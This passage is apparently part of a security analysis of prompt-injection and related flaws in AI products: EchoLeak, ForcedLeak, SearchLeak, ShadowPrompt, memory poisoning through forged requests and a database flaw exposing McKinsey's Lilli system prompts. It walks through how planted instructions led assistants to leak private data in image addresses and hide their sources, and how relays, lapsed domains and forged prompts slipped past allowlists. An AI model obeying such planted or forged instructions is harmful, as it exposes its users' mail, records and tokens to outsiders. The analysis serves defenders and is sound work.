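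This last step was a form of server-side request forgery. The researchers used an approved server to reach an outside server, the opposite direction from the TicketOracle attacks.

Copilot normally names the documents behind an answer, which might have alerted the employee to the strange email, but the researchers' instructions also got the model to leave the email out of those sources. Reddy and Gujral (2025) note in *EchoLeak*, a case study based on public material, that the employee would have seen nothing more suspicious than a broken image.

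The classifier and the removal filters failed because they relied on detecting harmful content in the text, and the researchers found forms of it that they missed. The CSP blocked requests to any address not on its list, so changing the text was not enough, and the researchers had to find an unsafe address on the list.

### The fix and the two severity scores

Aim Labs reported the flaw to Microsoft in January 2025. Reddy and Gujral date the first repairs to April and the full fix to May. Microsoft and Aim Labs published their accounts on June 11. Copilot runs on Microsoft's servers, so Microsoft could fix the flaw there without customers installing anything.

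Reddy and Gujral report that Microsoft began to strip certain links and images from outside content and added options to exclude outside messages from some Copilot answers. A month after the disclosure, Microsoft (2025) described its wider defenses in *How Microsoft defends against indirect prompt injection attacks*. They include "deterministic blocking" of known exfiltration methods, which relies on fixed rules that always give the same result for the same input, rather than on a classifier's estimate. These rules are dependable against the methods they cover, but Microsoft can't write a rule for a method until someone discovers it.

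The flaw's public record, CVE-2025-32711, contains two severity scores from the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), a standard formula that runs from 0 to 10. Microsoft scored the flaw 9.3, or critical, while the US government's National Vulnerability Database (NVD) scored it 7.5, or high. The copy of the record in the GCVE vulnerability database, *CVE-2025-32711* (GCVE, 2025), shows where they disagreed. Both judged that an attacker could exploit the flaw over the internet, with little difficulty and without an account, and cause a serious loss of confidentiality. Only Microsoft judged that the harm reached beyond the flawed component into something under separate control, and that an attacker could alter some data.

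Microsoft's judgment of how far the harm spread would by itself raise the CVSS score from 7.5 to 8.6, and its judgment about altered data accounts for the rest of the difference. The record gives no reasons for either judgment. The first depends on whether Copilot and the mailbox it searches count as one system or two, and the CVSS formula was not written with such assistants in mind. The scores therefore differ more because of how the flaw is classified than because of any dispute about what an attacker could do.

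No one is known to have used EchoLeak to steal data. Ravia says Microsoft confirmed that no customers were affected. Three days after the disclosure, the US cybersecurity agency CISA entered "none" for exploitation, and the entry was unchanged when the record was last updated in November 2026. Reddy and Gujral call EchoLeak the first "real-world" exploit of its kind, which is accurate only in that researchers demonstrated it on a working product.

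### ForcedLeak: an approved domain that anyone could buy

Agentforce is Salesforce's platform for building AI agents. The agents work with a company's customer relationship management (CRM) system, its database of customers and sales prospects. Many companies also use Salesforce's Web-to-Lead feature, which puts a form on a public website or at a trade-show stand. Whatever a visitor enters is saved in the CRM system as a "lead", a record of a possible customer.

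Noma Labs, part of the security company Noma Security, showed that a visitor could use this form to give instructions to an agent. The researchers put the instructions in a long free-text field, according to their report, which Nytro (2025) reposted on a security forum as *ForcedLeak*. The text stayed in the database until an employee asked Agentforce to look at the lead and reply to it. The agent did so, but it also followed the visitor's instructions. It looked up the email addresses of other leads and wrote them into the web address of an image.

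Noma first asked the agent a general-knowledge question unrelated to sales and took the correct answer as a sign that the agent's limits were too loose. That answer is weak evidence of the real problem, because restricting the agent to sales topics would not have stopped the attack. Looking up leads is part of a sales agent's job.

Salesforce's CSP should have prevented the browser from requesting the image, but its list of approved domains included an expired one that had once belonged to Salesforce. The researchers bought the domain for $5 and set up a server there to record incoming requests. Because the domain was still approved, the browser sent them the data. Noma wrote in its report that exfiltration "would have been impossible" without this gap.

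That is true of the image route, the one Noma demonstrated. Noma gave the flaw a CVSS score of 9.4. It reported a demonstration rather than a theft by criminals, but advised companies to search their existing leads for suspicious entries.

Noma reported the flaw on July 28, 2025, and Salesforce acknowledged it three days later. Salesforce took back the expired domain and, according to Willison's *ForcedLeak*, checked and corrected the rest of the list. On September 8, it began enforcing another control, Trusted URLs (Martin, 2025, *Agentforce Web-to-Lead Vulnerability Exposed*). Noma published its findings on September 25.

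PromptArmor's *One key way Salesforce mitigates AI risk* explains how Trusted URLs works in the Agentforce chat. Before the chat displays a reply, software replaces every address that is not on the customer's trusted list with a short notice, including addresses in links, images and page code. The browser never receives the original address, so it cannot request it. In an alert quoted by The Hacker News, Salesforce described the control as protection "after a successful prompt injection" and did not suggest that it would prevent the injection.

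### What an approved name does not guarantee

Ravia told The Hacker News that ForcedLeak was a variant of EchoLeak aimed at Salesforce. Both attacks follow the same route from an outsider's text to an image address. But the lists of approved addresses failed for different reasons, and fixing one list would not have prevented the attack on the other.

| | EchoLeak | ForcedLeak |
|---|---|---|
| How the outsider's text arrived | Email to an employee | Public sales form |
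| What the employee did | Asked Copilot a question that retrieved the email | Asked Agentforce to handle the lead |
| Data at risk | Email, files and chats in the prompt | Lead records in the CRM system |
| Approved address | A Microsoft Teams service | A domain Salesforce no longer owned |
| How data reached the researchers | The service forwarded the request | The researchers owned the domain |

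When a browser applies a CSP, it compares the server name in each request with the names on the list, but it does not check who owns the name. If a company lets a domain's registration lapse, anyone can buy the domain and point it to a server of their choice. Encryption does not prevent this, because the new owner can get a valid security certificate for the domain. The browser therefore treated Salesforce's expired domain the same way as before the registration lapsed.

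The browser also cannot check what an approved server does with a request. Many ordinary features, such as link previews, need a server to contact addresses that users supply. A server that contacts any address it receives can become a relay. Microsoft owned the Teams service throughout, so a check of domain registrations would have found nothing wrong.

One domain name can also cover material from many different people. SharePoint hosts sites for all of Microsoft's business customers under a shared domain, and the researchers used their own SharePoint site in the abandoned version of EchoLeak. PromptArmor warns Salesforce customers not to approve broad patterns that cover sites where outsiders can post.

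Companies therefore need to track who owns each listed domain, when its registration expires, and whether any service on it forwards requests. They can also narrow a CSP entry by adding a path, the part of an address after the server's name. In principle, this lets a company approve a folder of its own icons without approving a forwarding service on the same server.

### Why a minor weakness becomes serious

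Security testers have usually given a loose list of approved image addresses a low severity rating when they found no way to inject code or markup into the page. In an ordinary web application, the developer's code decides which images a page requests, so an attacker must first inject something, for instance through cross-site scripting, before a loose list can help them send data elsewhere.

A language model can provide the missing step even if the page's code has no flaw. The model reads private data and writes part of the page, including web addresses, so an attacker who can get text into the prompt can influence which address the browser requests and what data that address contains. The attacker then needs only a loose list of approved addresses to get the data out.

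cirosec's *Penetration Testing LLM-Based Web Applications* (2026) reports a case from the German security firm's own work. A client's CSP allowed images from a domain that an attacker could control, and the testers got the model to send out customers' email addresses. The firm concludes that a weakness "usually rated as uncritical" can become highly potent in such applications. It sells these tests and does not say how often it finds the combination, so its account gives little idea of how common the problem is. EchoLeak and ForcedLeak are better evidence that it matters, because both affected widely used products from companies with large security teams.

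Both are also combined attacks. A model that ignored the planted instructions would not have put the data in an address, and a sound list of approved addresses would have kept the browser from sending it automatically. Even then, the version of EchoLeak that used a link would have worked if the employee had clicked it. A CSP for images does not control where a clicked link leads, so stopping that version depended on the link filter.

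### Which defenses would have worked, and at what cost

Reddy and Gujral propose a long series of defenses and present a matrix showing which step of EchoLeak each one should block. The matrix is theoretical. A sentence beside it refers to "our tests", but they state in the limitations section that they ran no experiments. Their reasoning is still useful, and comparing it with ForcedLeak, which became public after they did their work, shows where it holds up.

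| Defense | Effect on EchoLeak | Effect on ForcedLeak | Cost in usefulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mark outside text so that the model treats it as data | Uncertain | Uncertain | Low |
| Leave outside content out unless the user asks for it | Stops it for most questions | None, since the employee asked for the lead | Answers omit relevant messages from customers and suppliers |
| Keep outside content apart from all other records | Stops the theft of retrieved documents | Stops it if the agent can see only that lead | Agent cannot compare a message or lead with other records |
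| CSP without relays or expired domains | Stops the image but not the link | Stops it | Some images and embedded features disappear |
| Display only images with a valid signature | Stops the image but not the link | Stops it | Only images approved in advance appear |
| Ask the user before each outside request | Depends on the user | Depends on the user | Frequent interruptions |

Reddy and Gujral write that separating trusted from untrusted text in the prompt could have blocked EchoLeak. They propose putting labels around outside content and instructing the model not to follow commands inside the labels. This would inconvenience users very little, but it works only if the model follows the instruction, and even the stronger labeling that Zverev and colleagues tested let some attacks through. The labels are worth adding, but neither Microsoft nor Salesforce could have relied on them to stop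 the theft.

Restricting what the model can retrieve is more dependable, because ordinary software enforces it. If Copilot had used only internal documents by default, most questions would not have brought the hostile email into the prompt, though a request to summarize recent emails still would have. The rule would also have made Copilot worse at a task people buy it for, since much of what an employee needs to know about a project may be in messages from customers.

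In ForcedLeak, the hostile text was in Salesforce's own database, so software could easily have classed it as internal. Even if the software had recorded that the text came from a public form, the other leads could have come from the same form, so sorting content into internal and outside material would not have protected one lead's email address from instructions in another. Protecting the address would have required limiting the agent to the lead it was handling, but then the agent could not have checked whether the same person had already written in.

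The controls on outgoing requests interfere less with the assistant's work. Reddy and Gujral recommend a strict CSP that approves only the company's own addresses and contains no broad patterns. Taken literally, this advice might not have stopped either attack, because Teams was a Microsoft service and the expired domain had belonged to Salesforce. In their matrix, they also list address lists as closing the gap that the Teams relay opened, which is true only if someone has already removed the relay from the list.

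The signed proxy on their list would be harder to get around. The browser loads images only through one of the company's servers. For each permitted image, the application creates a signature, a code computed from the address and a secret key, and the server rejects any request without a valid one. The model does not have the key, so it cannot sign an address it has invented. The application must sign only images it selected without the model, because automatically signing every address in the model's reply would remove the protection.

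Reddy and Gujral rate human approval highest in their matrix, with no failures against any step, which seems too generous. In EchoLeak, the employee would have had to judge a request to a Microsoft address, and in ForcedLeak, a request to a domain with a Salesforce-like name. Many people would have approved both. Confirmation makes more sense for actions whose effects a user can understand, such as canceling an order. Salesforce's *Security Advisories* show that the company began to require it for several such actions in August 2025 and warned customers that agents would ask for confirmation more often.

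Google chose a simpler approach for its Gemini assistant. According to Checkmarx, a software security company, Gemini does not display images from outside addresses. This would have stopped the automatic step in both attacks without the need to maintain a list of image sources. The restriction matters little for an assistant that mostly answers questions about email or sales leads, because few of those answers need a picture from another website. Links would still need to be handled separately.

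Willison reaches a similar conclusion about any system that combines private data, exposure to hostile text and a way to send data out. He calls this combination the "lethal trifecta" and argues that only removing one of the three reliably prevents this kind of theft. The way to send data out is usually the easiest to remove, because the assistant needs the private data to be useful and often has to read text from outsiders.

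Salesforce's Trusted URLs feature blocks much of that route but still depends on a list of approved domains. TechNadu's *Salesforce to Enforce Trusted URLs for Agentforce and Einstein AI* reports that administrators had to add every outside domain their agents needed or risk disrupting the service. For a newer product, Salesforce's *Add Trusted URLs for Agentforce Coworker (Beta)* likewise tells customers who connect an outside source, such as Google Drive, to enter its address by hand. An administrator under pressure to get a feature working may approve more domains than it needs. If a trusted domain later expires, or hosts a service that forwards requests, the control will let data through just as the two CSPs did.

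### Similar flaws in 2026

Researchers found the EchoLeak pattern in Copilot again a year later. *SearchLeak* (2026), by the security company Varonis, describes an attack on the search function of Microsoft 365 Copilot. Microsoft had fixed the flaw by the time the report was published in June. The victim had to click a link to a genuine Microsoft page. Text in the link became a request to Copilot, which searched the victim's mailbox and put what it found into an image address.

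A Microsoft safeguard turned page code in Copilot's replies into harmless text, but only after the reply was complete. The browser displayed the reply as it arrived, so it had already requested the image by then. The CSP allowed the request to Bing, Microsoft's search engine, because Bing was on the approved list. A Bing image-search feature then contacted the attacker's server.

Bing was already on the list that Ravia published in 2025, so closing the Teams relay did not remove the general problem. Reviewing the other approved services for the same behavior might have found it in Bing. Varonis now recommends such a review and says companies should sanitize replies before the browser displays any part of them.

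Penligent, a security vendor, lists severity scores for SearchLeak of 6.5 from Microsoft and 7.5 from the NVD, while Varonis reports that Microsoft separately rated its severity "critical". For EchoLeak, Microsoft's score was instead well above the NVD's, so the scores are a poor guide to which flaw was more dangerous. CISA recorded no exploitation of SearchLeak either.

Varonis also found two flaws in the free consumer version of Copilot that let an attacker steal data after a single click. It reported the first, Reprompt, on August 31, 2025, and Microsoft fixed it on January 13, 2026, according to BeyondMachines. The second, CoSnitch, exposed email, calendar entries and chat history. Varonis reported it in December 2025, and the final fix came on August 18, 2026 (Kantra, 2026, *Microsoft patches a Copilot flaw that let one click steal your data*). Because these fixes took four to eight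 months, companies have reason not to rely on the vendor alone, although customers have little control over a service that runs on Microsoft's machines.

In April 2026, Capsule Security disclosed two more flaws, PipeLeak in Agentforce and ShareLeak in Copilot Studio, Microsoft's tool for building agents. ShareLeak, like ForcedLeak, began with text that an outsider entered in a form. Claw Times reports that Microsoft patched ShareLeak in January but that Capsule found the patch did not fully prevent exfiltration. OECD's *Prompt Injection Attacks Lead to Data Leaks in Microsoft and Salesforce AI* (2026), an entry in a register of AI incidents, treats both flaws as cases of actual harm. However, Claw Times describes only vulnerabilities that Capsule disclosed, so the leaked data may have come from the researchers' own tests.

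Salesforce responded to PipeLeak by requiring human confirmation, by default, before an agent acts by email. This suggests that the data could leave in an email the agent sent rather than in a web address the browser requested. The Trusted URLs feature would not have stopped that, because it checks the web addresses in a reply, not the recipients of an email.

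## A browser extension that accepted a website's prompts as the user's

ShadowPrompt was a flaw in a browser extension made by Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models. A hostile web page could send the assistant a prompt, and the extension passed it to the model as a request from the user. This put outsiders in a stronger position than they have with Copilot, whose model might not follow emailed instructions because they arrive as part of a document. Koi, a company that helps businesses monitor their browser extensions, disclosed the flaw in March 2026, after it had been fixed.

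Like EchoLeak and ForcedLeak, this vulnerability began with a list of approved addresses. Microsoft's and Salesforce's lists controlled where a browser could send data, while the Claude extension's list controlled which websites could send it prompts.

### What the assistant could reach

The extension puts Claude in a sidebar of the Chrome browser, and Koi counted more than three million users. A user types a task, and Claude opens pages, reads them, clicks links and fills in forms. Anthropic's *Claude in Chrome is generally available* explains that Claude does this with the user's existing logins. When a user logs in to Gmail, the browser stores a session cookie and attaches it to later requests to Gmail, whether the user or Claude makes them, so Claude needs no password. ThaiCERT's *Chrome Extension “Claude” Poses Security Risks* (2026) relays a warning from the security company Zenity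 Labs that this gives Claude continuing access to services such as Google Drive, Slack and a company's internal tools.

Browsers normally keep websites apart, so a page on one site cannot read the user's mail on another, even when the user is logged in to both. An assistant has to cross that boundary to be useful, for example to copy a date from an email into a calendar on a different site. Anyone who can give the assistant instructions can therefore use it to reach the user's data on other sites.

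Most instructions came from the user, but the extension also accepted them from Anthropic's website. Anthropic had built a demonstration for new users in which a web page sent the extension a message containing a prompt, and the extension passed the prompt to Claude to carry out.

### Two faults that were harmless to the assistant separately

The extension checked where each message came from, but it accepted any subdomain of claude.ai. Subdomains are separate names under the same domain, and companies use them for things like file storage or services that a supplier runs. The demonstration did not need the extension to accept every subdomain, and the eventual fix accepted only the main site.

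One subdomain hosted a CAPTCHA, a puzzle meant to tell people from programs, supplied by Arkose Labs. An older version still on the server accepted messages from any website without checking the sender, and it inserted text from those messages into the page as code. Together, these mistakes created a cross-site scripting (XSS) flaw, which the current version did not have. A hostile page could load the old CAPTCHA in an invisible frame and run its own script there.

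The attack needed both the broad list and the XSS flaw. Without the XSS flaw, the extension would have rejected the attacker's messages because the attacker's site was not part of claude.ai. If the extension had accepted messages only from the main site, the attacker could still have run a script on the puzzle's subdomain, but the extension would have rejected the script's messages and the browser would have kept it away from the user's mail. With both faults, the attacker could use the old puzzle to send messages from an approved address, and the extension accepted any prompt from that address.

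The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, writes that neither fault mattered alone. Neither would have given an attacker control of the assistant by itself, but an XSS flaw on a company's domain is worth fixing anyway, because an attacker could use it to show visitors a false login page under the company's name. The Alliance also points out that a supplier's code inherits the trust given to the domain it runs on, as do old versions that nobody has deleted. A reviewer who examined only the extension and the current version of the puzzle would have found an overly broad allowlist but no way to exploit it.

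### What Koi showed and what it inferred

Koi published a video in which a hostile website used the assistant to steal a Google access token, which a program can use in place of a password. The token gave lasting access to the victim's Gmail, Drive and Contacts. Updating the extension would not have canceled a token that an attacker already had.

Koi's other statements about the harm have less direct support.

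| Koi's statement | Basis |
|---|---|
| A web page could submit a prompt as if the user had written it | Demonstrated, and the demonstration failed after the fix |
| An attacker could obtain a lasting Google access token | Shown in the video |
| The page could open the sidebar and work in background tabs | Stated; the video used the active tab |
| An attacker could read Drive files, export chat histories and send emails | Inferred from what the assistant can do for its user |

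The inferences are plausible. LayerX, a browser-security company, later got the same extension to send an email and share a Drive file, although LayerX reached the assistant by a different route.

Koi's claim that an attacker "completely controls your browser" goes further than its evidence. The attacker controlled the requests, but the model still had to carry them out and could have refused some. In its written account, Koi doesn't report how many attempts it made or how often the model refused. Koi says that no permission prompt appeared, but not whether the extension was set to ask before acting. The video therefore shows that a serious theft was possible, but gives little idea of how reliably the attack worked.

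Neither Koi nor The Hacker News reports that anyone used the flaw against real users. This is only mildly reassuring, because the victim would have seen no sign of the hidden frame, and the prompt would have looked like an ordinary request. Anthropic appears to have published no statement on ShadowPrompt, so Koi's timeline is the main evidence of Anthropic's response.

### The repairs

Koi reported the flaw on December 26, 2025, and Anthropic confirmed it the next day. On January 15, 2026, Anthropic released a version of the extension that accepted messages only from the exact origin claude.ai. Three days later, Koi found that its demonstration no longer worked. The fix made the extension's origin check stricter and did not change the model.

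Anthropic closed the report on January 27 but reopened it two days later because people with older versions of the extension were still exposed while the old puzzle remained online. Koi then reported the XSS flaw to Arkose on February 3. Arkose confirmed it within a day and fixed it on February 19. Koi ran a final test on February 24 and found both problems resolved.

People who had not updated therefore remained exposed for 55 days after the first report. Either fix alone was enough to stop the attack, so Koi or Anthropic could have shortened this period by contacting Arkose at the start. Arkose took 16 days to fix its flaw after learning of it. At that pace, a report on December 26 would have led to a fix by about January 11, protecting everyone, including users of the old extension, four days before the new version came out.

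The exact origin check identifies the website a message comes from, but not which program inside the page sent it. Other browser extensions can run scripts inside pages the user visits, and LayerX reported in May 2026 that another extension could still give Claude instructions this way. According to The Hacker News (2026), Anthropic has since restricted such messages to nine fixed tasks. Malwarebytes objects in *Claude for Chrome flaw could let rogue extensions access your Gmail* (2026) that this limited what scripts could ask for without restricting which scripts could ask. The problem also affects assistants in Edge, Comet and Opera Neon, according to Ofonagoro's *BragJack Shows How Malicious Extensions Can Hijack AI Browser Agents* (2026).

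The objection is fair, but a fixed list of tasks would still have made ShadowPrompt much less harmful. Even with both original faults, the hostile page could only have started one of Anthropic's prepared tasks. A product demonstration doesn't need to accept free text from a web page.

### Why a scan of outside content would have missed it

In November 2025, a month before Koi's report, Anthropic described how it protected the extension from prompt injection. It trained Claude to refuse instructions planted in simulated web pages, and it used classifiers to scan "all untrusted content that enters the model's context window". In its tests, 1.4 percent of the attacks that Claude Opus 4.5 encountered succeeded.

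That figure does not measure the risk from ShadowPrompt, because the tests used hostile text in material the assistant reads while working. Koi's text arrived in the channel reserved for the user, so a classifier that inspects only outside material would not have examined it. Anthropic may also have had checks on user messages, but if so, they did not stop Koi's demonstration.

Scanning the user's messages as well would be of limited help. An instruction to open Gmail and forward a message is suspicious in a web page, because web pages do not normally contain such instructions, but in the user's channel it may be what the user wants. A classifier can still flag a request that is dangerous whoever makes it, such as one to extract a login token, but it has much less evidence to use when the request resembles everyday work.

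Training a model to rank instructions by source does not help either, and may make the problem worse. A model that gives the user's instructions priority over a web page's will give a forged user message the same priority. In Yang and Hu's experiment, refusals did not stop the agent's own user from exploiting any of the flaws, and ShadowPrompt let any website the victim visited send prompts as the user.

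By August 2026, Anthropic had added a classifier that compares each action Claude is about to take with the user's original request. This is a sensible way to catch a web page that diverts the assistant from its task, but it doesn't help if the original request is forged, because a harmful action will then match the request. The classifier also judges whether an action is safe, so it might still block the theft of a token.

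In CyberScoop's *Flaw in Claude’s Chrome extension*, Ax Sharma of Manifold Security commented on LayerX's findings and called "monitoring AI agents at the prompt layer" fundamentally insufficient. ShadowPrompt supports this view because a forged prompt can have the same wording as a real one, and only the software that received the message can identify where it came from.

For the same reason, ShadowPrompt is a borderline case of a combined attack. A correct origin check would have prevented the harm, but it is less clear that a model immune to injection would have. If immunity means ignoring instructions in web pages and documents, it would have made no difference, because the prompts appeared to come from the user. Immunity could also mean recognizing an attacker's instructions wherever they appear, but no model could do that from the text alone.

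Users and administrators can still limit the damage without recognizing the attack. Anthropic's *Use Claude in Chrome safely* recommends a separate browser profile without access to sensitive accounts, and administrators can restrict the assistant to approved sites. If the profile is not logged in to Gmail, a website's prompt cannot make the assistant open the user's mailbox, though the user also loses the assistant's help with email.

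### False entries in an assistant's memory

ShadowPrompt worked while the hostile page was open. A website could influence an assistant for longer if it could write to the assistant's memory, the facts and preferences that some assistants keep from one conversation to the next.

Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian describe how this could happen through cross-site request forgery, an old web attack in which a hostile page makes the visitor's browser send a request to another site where the visitor is logged in. The browser attaches the login cookie automatically, so the site may carry out the request as if the visitor had made it. Attackers have typically used it to change account settings or move money. In their scenario, the request saves a memory, such as a false statement that a certain digital wallet is an institution's verified payment address.

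Nothing visible happens at first. In a later session, perhaps on an unrelated topic, the user asks where to send a payment. The assistant retrieves the entry and recommends the attacker's wallet. By then the user has long since closed the hostile page and has little reason to connect it with the answer.

Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian note that the entry needs only a made-up fact or a false preference, not an instruction, which makes detection even harder. A plain statement about a payment address contains no command for a classifier to detect, and even a model that ignored every injected command could repeat the statement, because nothing would indicate that it was false.

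Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian constructed this scenario, but LayerX had reported a similar attack on a real product, OpenAI's ChatGPT, in October 2025. In LayerX's account, a logged-in user clicks a link to a hostile page, which forges a request that plants hidden instructions in ChatGPT's memory. When the user later asks for help with a program, ChatGPT adds a line that fetches code from the attacker's server. ChatGPT attached a warning to the program, but LayerX considered it easy to miss.

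LayerX says the flaw lets attackers "execute remote code", but in its example ChatGPT wrote the dangerous program and the user still had to run it. LayerX reported the flaw to OpenAI and withheld the technical details, which was responsible but keeps outsiders from checking the result. Its report is stronger evidence than a constructed scenario but weaker than Koi's, which included the vendor's confirmation and a test of the fix.

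The attack affected ChatGPT users in any browser, and because the memory is tied to the account, a false entry would also be present on the user's other devices. LayerX considered users of Atlas, OpenAI's own browser, especially exposed because Atlas keeps them logged in to ChatGPT by default. It also found that Atlas stopped 6 of 103 malicious pages and other web attacks, or about 6 percent, compared with 53 percent for Edge and 47 percent for Chrome. These figures indicate how easily a user might land on a hostile page, but not how easily that page could then alter the memory.

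### Protecting what the assistant remembers

Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian advise developers to treat every write to memory as a security-sensitive change. The standard protection against forged requests is a random secret that the server places in its own pages and requires with each change. Another website cannot read the secret, so its forged request fails. The server can also check the request's origin, and a cookie setting can stop the browser from sending the login cookie with requests from other websites.

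These protections do not depend on the model, but ShadowPrompt shows a gap in them. The cookie setting treats all subdomains of a domain as one site, so it would not stop a request from a compromised subdomain. A hostile script running inside the trusted page can also read the secret and send its request from the approved origin. Validating requests therefore works only if developers keep hostile scripts out of the pages they trust.

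Asking the user to confirm important entries can cover some of the remaining cases. People can judge a proposed memory more easily than the web addresses in EchoLeak and ForcedLeak, because they know whether they have just told the assistant about a new payment address. The question has to appear where a page's scripts cannot answer it. One Claude feature did not meet this condition, according to The Hacker News' *Malicious Browser Extensions Could Use Claude Dispatch to Run Code* (2026). LayerX also recommends making each approval valid only once and for one specific action, so that a script cannot reuse it for something else.

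Users would tire of confirming every entry, and some products save memories automatically. The Atlas browser, for instance, has "browser memories" that let ChatGPT retain key details from a user's browsing (Fortune, 2025). Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian therefore recommend recording where each memory came from and separating those the user approved from those the assistant saved on its own. An assistant could then use a detail from a web page to suggest a restaurant, but not to decide where to send money.

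Such a record is unreliable if the server marks every request from a logged-in browser as the user's own, because a forged entry will then receive the most trusted label. A more useful record would link each entry to the conversation message that produced it. A forged request to the memory store has no such message, although a prompt forged as in ShadowPrompt would.

The link would also help the company clean up after an attack. Repairing the server stops new forged requests, but false entries already in memory can keep affecting the assistant's answers. With a record of sources, the company could find entries that no conversation explains and either remove them or ask the user about them.

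## A database flaw that left McKinsey's system prompts open to rewriting

Changing an application's stored system prompt affects everyone who uses it, rather than the one user misled by a false entry in an assistant's memory. In February 2026, a security firm got into the database behind Lilli, an internal assistant at the consultancy McKinsey. The firm said an outsider could have used the same route to rewrite Lilli's system prompts without logging in.

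Lilli, McKinsey's AI platform, uses the firm's own research to answer consultants' questions. They use it to plan strategy, analyze data and prepare client presentations. CodeWall, a London start-up that tests companies' defenses with AI agents, made the flaw public on March 9 in *How We Hacked McKinsey's AI Platform*. It wrote that McKinsey had more than 43,000 employees and that Lilli processed over 500,000 prompts a month.

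### From public documentation to the database

CodeWall gave its agent no password or inside information. The agent reached the database within two hours. Paul Price, CodeWall's founder, told The Stack that the attack used $20 worth of model tokens.

The agent started with the documentation for Lilli's programming interface, which McKinsey had left open to the public. The documentation listed more than 200 endpoints, the addresses at which a server accepts requests from other programs. Twenty-two of them did not require authentication.

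One of the 22 endpoints saved users' searches in the database and had an SQL injection flaw. The developers had parameterized the values in each request, which is the standard protection. But the server also copied the names of the data fields from the request into the database command, and parameterization does not cover names. D'Angelo points out in *McKinsey's Lilli Looks More Like an API Security Failure* that OWASP's guidance already warns of this gap. Developers usually close it by accepting only names from a fixed list.

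Lilli had been in use for more than two years, and Price said that neither McKinsey's own tools nor its outside testers had found the flaw. The security analyst Edward Kiledjian writes in *CodeWall says it hacked McKinsey's AI platform* that they probably missed it because most testing tools try hostile values and ignore field names.

Lilli also lacked object-level authorization in at least one place. Combined with the injection flaw, this let the agent read individual employees' search histories. The agent attacked the database directly, whereas prompt-to-SQL attacks reach the database through the language model.

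CodeWall emailed McKinsey on March 1, the day after its agent found the flaw. On March 2, McKinsey closed the unauthenticated endpoints, took a development site offline and removed the documentation from public view. These repairs blocked the access the agent had used, but CodeWall's timeline includes no change to where Lilli stores its prompts.

### What CodeWall showed

CodeWall reported large numbers, but several of them need qualifying.

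| Material | Reported number | What remains unclear |
|---|---|---|
| Chat messages | 46.5 million | How many the agent read |
| Files | 728,000 | Whether it could open any of them |
| User accounts | 57,000 | Why they outnumber the employees |
| Research passages that Lilli can retrieve | 3.68 million | How many the agent read |
| System prompts and model settings | 95 sets | Whether it tested write access to them |

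A person close to McKinsey told the Financial Times, in *McKinsey rushes to fix AI system after hacker exposes flaws*, that the files were stored separately and were "never at risk". The agent may therefore have seen only their names. CodeWall also mentioned direct download addresses, but it told the newspaper that the agent stopped trying to access files once it had found the security problems.

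Kiledjian objects that CodeWall blurs the difference between data it could have reached, data it read and data it copied. The post contains no screenshots or other proof, and CodeWall has not published the exact queries. Withholding them was reasonable, but it means outsiders cannot check the numbers.

In its *Statement on strengthening safeguards within the Lilli tool* (2026), McKinsey confirmed a vulnerability and said it had fixed the flaw within hours. An investigation supported by an outside forensics firm found no evidence that the researcher or anyone else without authorization had accessed client data. This finding about actual access is compatible with most of CodeWall's account, which described what could be accessed. McKinsey's statement covers only client information and does not mention employees' chats or the system prompts.

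It is least certain whether an attacker could have changed the prompts. CodeWall claimed full read and write access to the database and wrote that an attacker "could have rewritten those prompts", but it did not report rewriting any and described its testing as limited to verification. The flawed endpoint saved searches, so its database account must have had some write access. Whether that account could also change the prompts depends on its permissions, which neither company has published.

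Later accounts dropped these qualifications. *Two Early 2026 AI Exposures* (2026), by Jon Iwry of Wharton's Accountable AI Lab, describes 95 "fully writeable" system prompts and access to 728,000 confidential files. CodeWall's own figure of 95 includes model settings as well as prompts, and counts what the agent found, not what it tried to change.

CodeWall also had a commercial reason to present the case dramatically. Its post ends with an invitation to companies that want this kind of testing, and the firm launched in October with $4 million in funding, according to SC Media UK's *CodeWall launches with $4 million to offer autonomous AI hacking agents*. But Price told The Stack that McKinsey's team read and amended the post before publication. If so, McKinsey could have corrected gross errors, so the general outline is believable even though McKinsey has not endorsed the figures.

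### How a write to the database becomes control of the model

An application that keeps its system prompt in a database fetches the text before calling the model. If an attacker edits the record, the model receives the new wording as the developer's instructions, so the attacker does not need to trick the model.

An attacker could also change Lilli's answers without editing the prompts. D'Angelo notes that altered retrieval data changes which documents the model receives, and altered permissions could let the model use another employee's history. If the attacker changed a figure in a stored research passage, Lilli could repeat the false figure and cite a genuine McKinsey document as its source.

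Guo and Cai (2025), in *System Prompt Poisoning*, tested how readily models follow altered system prompts. They added plain instructions that biased the results of five kinds of task, such as classifying spam and finding flaws in code. These instructions were highly effective on all five models they tried, including GPT-4o and DeepSeek R1. In one case, a model failed to report a vulnerability it had previously found after being told that the code it would receive contained none. Guo and Cai suggest that the models complied because the instructions were clear and broke no rule.

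Planting faulty reasoning in worked examples was subtler but less reliable, and it failed on the smaller DeepSeek R1 model in every task. The study gives broad ratings instead of success rates, and the models it tested are now old. Newer models may refuse a system prompt with openly harmful instructions, but they would probably follow one that tells them to favor a certain supplier, since many honest developers give such instructions.

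An unauthorized edit to a system prompt has taken effect in at least one live product. On May 14, 2025, someone changed the system prompt of Grok, the chatbot that xAI runs on the social network X, and Grok kept steering its answers toward "white genocide" in South Africa. In a statement quoted in VentureBeat's *Elon Musk's xAI tries to explain Grok's South African race relations freakout*, xAI said that the edit had bypassed its review process. People noticed quickly because the answers were so strange. Consultants would have had much more trouble noticing a subtle edit to Lilli, such as one that made it slightly too optimistic about one kind of investment.

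### An AI attack or an ordinary flaw?

D'Angelo, who co-founded the AI-testing company Promptfoo, argues that Lilli was an ordinary failure of application security. Every step CodeWall reported would have worked on a database with no language model attached, and McKinsey removed the flaw by fixing endpoints, without retraining or replacing a model. A company that treats the case as an AI risk may spend its money on prompt filters while its interface still accepts unauthenticated requests. Kiledjian agrees and calls the phrase "AI platform hack" effective marketing.

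The best argument on the other side is that an attacker could change part of Lilli's logic without releasing any code, because that part was ordinary text in a database. In most business software, the logic is in code, and changes to it go through review and release. Wharton's Iwry therefore sees a threat to the integrity of corporate decisions as well as to confidentiality. After an ordinary data breach, investigators ask what the intruder copied. Iwry would also have them ask whether anyone altered the model's behavior and whether the company needs to recheck advice the model gave in the meantime.

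This danger is less new than it sounds, because databases have always held records that control how software behaves, such as prices, permissions and bank details. The main difference is that one sentence added to a system prompt can influence answers on any subject, while a changed price affects only one product.

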